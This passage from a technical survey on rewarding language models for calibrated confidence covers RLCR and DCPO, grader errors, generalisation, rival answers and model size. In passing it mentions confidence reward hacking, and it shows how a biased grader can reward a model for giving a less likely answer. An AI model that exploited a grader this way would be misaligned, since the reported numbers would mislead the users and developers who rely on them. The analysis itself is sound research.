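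Other experiments found a smaller loss of accuracy or none. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 in mathematics. On DeepMath, Tan and colleagues' small model lost between 1.4 and 2.1 points at every level of difficulty. Wu and colleagues' model gained 3.4 points on BeyondAIME with the same reward. If accuracy and calibration were fundamentally in conflict, the loss should be more consistent across experiments.

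RLCR's weaker incentive to improve on hard questions may explain part of it. A small increase in p, the probability of a correct answer, raises the expected reward 2p times as much as it would under a correctness-only reward. That is half as much at p = 0.25 and 1.8 times as much at p = 0.9. This explanation fits the pattern for Qwen3-8B and Llama, but not the gain Wu and colleagues report on a very hard set.

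The best evidence for separate signals comes from Ma and colleagues, who removed only that part of DCPO. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. Separate signals also prevent confidence reward hacking.

Separate signals may have a drawback, because they lack the incentive to check work that the p² in RLCR's expected reward provides. Suppose one way of reasoning always leaves the model 50% sure, and another includes a check that leaves it 90% sure half of the time and 10% sure the other half. Both have an accuracy of 50%. Under RLCR the first earns 0.25 on average and the second (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, so training favors the check. With separate signals, both earn the same. DCPO's results show no sign of this drawback. On AIME 2025, for example, its AUROC was 0.951, compared with 0.621 for RLCR.

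DCPO's good calibration is also surprising because its confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It uses the absolute-difference reward that Tan and colleagues criticized, with a target halfway between the verdict on the answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the group's answers that are right. Suppose the model solves a question 70% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Stating the median target, 0.85, earns the most reward on average, so a model that maximized this reward would be overconfident by 15 points. Ma and colleagues' theorem about DCPO's optimum assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

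The simpler variants fit the theory even less well. If the target is the group's share alone, the best confidence to report is close to the model's true chance of solving the question, whereas if the target is the verdict alone, it is 0 or 1. Yet the first variant was worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.209 against 0.138 for the second. The second may have done well because rounding to 0 or 1 does little harm to ECE if the model can tell most of its right answers from its wrong ones. Knowing which report a reward favours in theory wasn't enough to predict which model would be better calibrated.

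### What a marking error does to the number

Even a model that maximizes its reward learns the probability that the grader will mark its answer right. Suppose the grader makes the wrong decision on 10% of answers, whether they are right or wrong. An answer with a true probability p of being correct then has a probability of

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

of being marked right, and this is the number that earns the most.

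| True probability of being correct | Best number to state |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 0% | 10% |

The grader's errors push every stated confidence towards the middle. A user who acts only on answers with at least 95% confidence would never act, even when the model is certain and right. Testing the model with the same grader won't detect the problem, because the stated confidence exactly matches how often that grader marks answers correct, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

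If the error rate is known and is the same for all answers, the developer can reverse the formula. Real graders make more errors on some answers than on others, and this can affect which answer the model gives. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being correct, but the grader recognises its wording only half of the time. Another has a 40% chance of being correct, and the grader always recognises its wording. Their chances of being marked right are 30% and 40%, so under RLCR the first earns at most 0.09 on average and the second at most 0.16. The model therefore earns more by giving the answer that is less likely to be correct. A correctness-only reward would also favour that answer.

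The simplest way to limit such errors is to train only on questions that a program can mark reliably, such as Damani and colleagues' mathematics problems with numerical answers. For HotpotQA they required an exact string match, which can reject a right answer worded differently from the reference. On four of the six other datasets, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the answers instead. The RLCR model therefore learned to state its confidence under a strict grader and was partly tested under a more lenient one, which could account for some of its calibration error on those four datasets.

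A grader also needs a rule for scoring answers such as "there isn't enough information". When Yu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with the *Rewarding Doubt* method, the model declined to answer 34.5% of HotpotQA questions, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks the information should say so with 100% confidence or guess with a confidence near zero.

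### Long answers and rewards based on meaning

Marking is harder still when an answer makes many claims. If a biography contains 20 independent statements, each 95% likely to be correct, the chance that all are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the grader accepts only a flawless biography, the truthful confidence is 36%, which gives a reader little idea that nearly every statement is reliable. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method that has the model state a confidence after every sentence and scores each confidence with the logarithmic rule. This gives the reader more useful numbers, but the grader has to judge every sentence, including vague ones.

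Yu and colleagues estimate a model's confidence from how much its sampled answers agree in meaning, rather than having it state a number. They train the model to make this agreement a better predictor of correctness. Each output earns 1 for being right, plus a weighted bonus. For a right answer, the bonus is the share of the other outputs in its group that agree with it, and for a wrong answer it is the share that disagree. The bonus's weight rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

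After training, 16 sampled answers are grouped by meaning, and their spread is converted into a confidence. The confidence is 1 if all the answers agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two meanings.

This reward has no guarantee like RLCR's. Suppose the weight is 1 and a question has two possible answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. Always giving the likelier answer earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, while giving the two answers 60% and 40% of the time earns 1.04. The best policy is to give the likelier answer every time, which produces 100% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right. The reward can also favor wrong answers over the model's best one. If the best answer has only a 40% chance of being right, repeating it earns 0.8 on average, but writing a different wrong answer every time earns 1.

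In practice the method worked fairly well. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was between 0.097 and 0.115 for the three models, about half of what Yu and colleagues found for RLCR. That comparison gives the new method an advantage, because its confidence comes from 16 samples and RLCR's from a single answer. When Llama was trained on the bonus alone, its accuracy fell to about 3%. With the full reward it reached 27.0%, compared with 30.8% for correctness-only training. Averaged over four datasets, no model lost more than two points of accuracy relative to correctness-only training.

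Yu and colleagues also tested replacing their usual grader, a language model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing, with a measure of word overlap. Average ECE changed by less than 0.01, but AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.06. On HotpotQA, where most answers are short names, the AUROC loss was at most 0.019. On MS MARCO, where answers are full sentences, the loss was 0.149 for Qwen and 0.131 for Mistral. Word overlap seems adequate for names but poor for sentences, which can have the same meaning with few words in common.

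### Questions unlike those in training

The expected reward in the theorem is an average over the training questions, so a model can maximize it and still be badly calibrated on other kinds of questions. Similarly, a model can be calibrated on a whole dataset but miscalibrated on one group within it.

For the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA, ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the six other datasets. This was still less than half the 0.46 for correctness-only training, and better than the 0.24 for the best separate classifier. AUROC hardly changed, at 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere. The model therefore ranked its answers about as well as before, but its stated confidence no longer matched its accuracy. A developer with some labelled answers from the new domain could correct much of this mismatch by fitting a curve that maps stated confidence to accuracy.

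The RLCR model trained on mathematics generalised less well. Its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.25 on other subjects and its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60. Its Brier score there was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. The supervised warm-up on DeepSeek-R1's rationales improved calibration on these subjects but lowered accuracy by about seven points. RLCR's theorem does not rule out such a loss, because it applies to the reward and not to abilities a model loses in an earlier stage of training.

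Damani and colleagues suggest several reasons why RLCR generalizes better than a classifier. The model can reason about its uncertainty on an unfamiliar question, and it can use the same internal representations that produced the answer. Its accuracy also keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so it has to keep adjusting its stated confidence, which may make the skill more robust. Only the first reason has been tested directly, by removing the rationale, which raised ECE on the other datasets.

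Calibration depends on more than distance from the training questions. The table gives accuracy and ECE for the three models that Yu and colleagues trained on HotpotQA with RLCR's reward.

| Model | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | MS MARCO | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2%, 0.176 | 64.9%, 0.094 | 29.4%, 0.234 | 39.5%, 0.150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0%, 0.237 | 56.9%, 0.089 | 32.1%, 0.203 | 32.4%, 0.267 |
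| Mistral 7B | 30.4%, 0.212 | 63.1%, 0.061 | 31.3%, 0.267 | 39.0%, 0.194 |

All three models were better calibrated on TriviaQA, which they had not trained on, than on HotpotQA, which they had. TriviaQA was by far the easiest set for them, and a model's confidence can't exceed its accuracy by much when it usually answers correctly. A low ECE on new questions can therefore reflect easy questions as much as calibration that generalises, so a test of generalisation should also include hard questions.

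### Confidence in rival answers

If a question has only one right answer, the probabilities of different answers can't add up to more than 1. RLCR's reward scores one answer at a time, so it doesn't compare the model's confidence in one answer with its confidence in another. To check whether the total stayed within this limit anyway, Damani and colleagues sampled several outputs for each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages.

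On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums clustered tightly around 1. On other datasets they were often above 1, though closer to 1 than the correctness-only model's sums. The RLCR model could still state high confidence in answers that contradict each other.

Suppose five outputs answer "Paris" and five answer "Lyon", all with 80% confidence. The confidences for the two answers sum to 1.6. At most half of the outputs can be right, so the model is overconfident on this question by at least 30 points. Because this check doesn't require the correct answer, it is easy to use in a new domain. It can't detect every error, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer with 100% confidence has a sum of exactly 1.

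A trained model can also state different confidences for the same answer. Yu and colleagues found that this happened often when they sampled repeatedly from a Llama model trained with RLCR's reward. Damani and colleagues had found little variation, but they kept the reasoning and the answer fixed and varied only the rationale. Some variation is legitimate when the reasoning differs, since one argument for "Paris" may be stronger than another. But a user who sees only one output can't tell whether the stated confidence reflects the strength of the argument or chance.

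One remedy is to have the model list several answers in the same output, with a probability for each, and to score the whole list. According to Tan and colleagues, the 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill already considered a list of answers with a fixed bonus if the right one is included. RLCR's reward extends to this case. Let the model list different answers with confidences c₁ to c_K, and give it

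1 if any listed answer is right − Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 otherwise. If only one answer can be right and answer i has probability pᵢ, the expected reward is

Σ pᵢ² − Σ (cᵢ − pᵢ)².

Stating the true probabilities again maximizes the expected reward, and these can't add up to more than 1. Listing an answer with its true probability pᵢ adds pᵢ² to the expected reward, so listing an answer that has no chance of being correct adds nothing. If the true probabilities of two answers are 0.5 and 0.3, stating 0.8 for both lowers the expected reward by 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34.

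Ordinary RLCR penalizes a model just as much for stating 0.8 for two rival answers in separate outputs. A list helps because the model has already written the first answer and its number when it assesses the second, so it can take the first into account. This works best when there are only a few plausible answers, such as the possible diagnoses for a set of symptoms. Damani and colleagues consider it generally impractical to list and score every possible answer when there are very many. Tan and colleagues leave rewards for whole answer distributions to future work.

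### Ungraded outputs and larger models

Training rewards a model for stating a truthful confidence number only in outputs that a grader scores. Many questions that people ask a chatbot, such as whether to accept a job offer or how to interpret a poem, have no answer key to grade against. The number a model gives when a user later asks whether it is really sure is also unscored, unless training included such exchanges. In these cases calibration depends entirely on generalisation, which is hard to check because measuring calibration also requires grades.

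Filtering the training questions widens this gap. Damani and colleagues' mathematics set, for example, leaves out proofs and problems that a Llama model solved more than 70% of the time. Both filters are sensible for training, but the trained model will also state its confidence when it answers proof questions and easy problems.

How far the results apply to the largest models is also uncertain. Bereket and Leskovec's language model had 4 billion parameters, Damani and colleagues' main model had 7 billion, and the largest that Ma and colleagues trained had 14 billion. At Cohere, Finlay and colleagues trained models with up to 30 billion parameters using CALIBER. This is a published case of a commercial developer training with such a reward, though in a research experiment.

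In the one direct comparison of model sizes that Ma and colleagues' results allow, the larger model was more accurate but not better calibrated on average. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, both trained with RLCR's reward, had an average ECE of about 0.14 over five mathematics sets. The larger model's ECE was lower on three of the sets, the same on AIME 2024 and higher on AIME 2025, where it was 0.228 compared with 0.134 for the smaller model. Two sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to assume that a larger model will come closer to the reward's optimum without further changes to its training.
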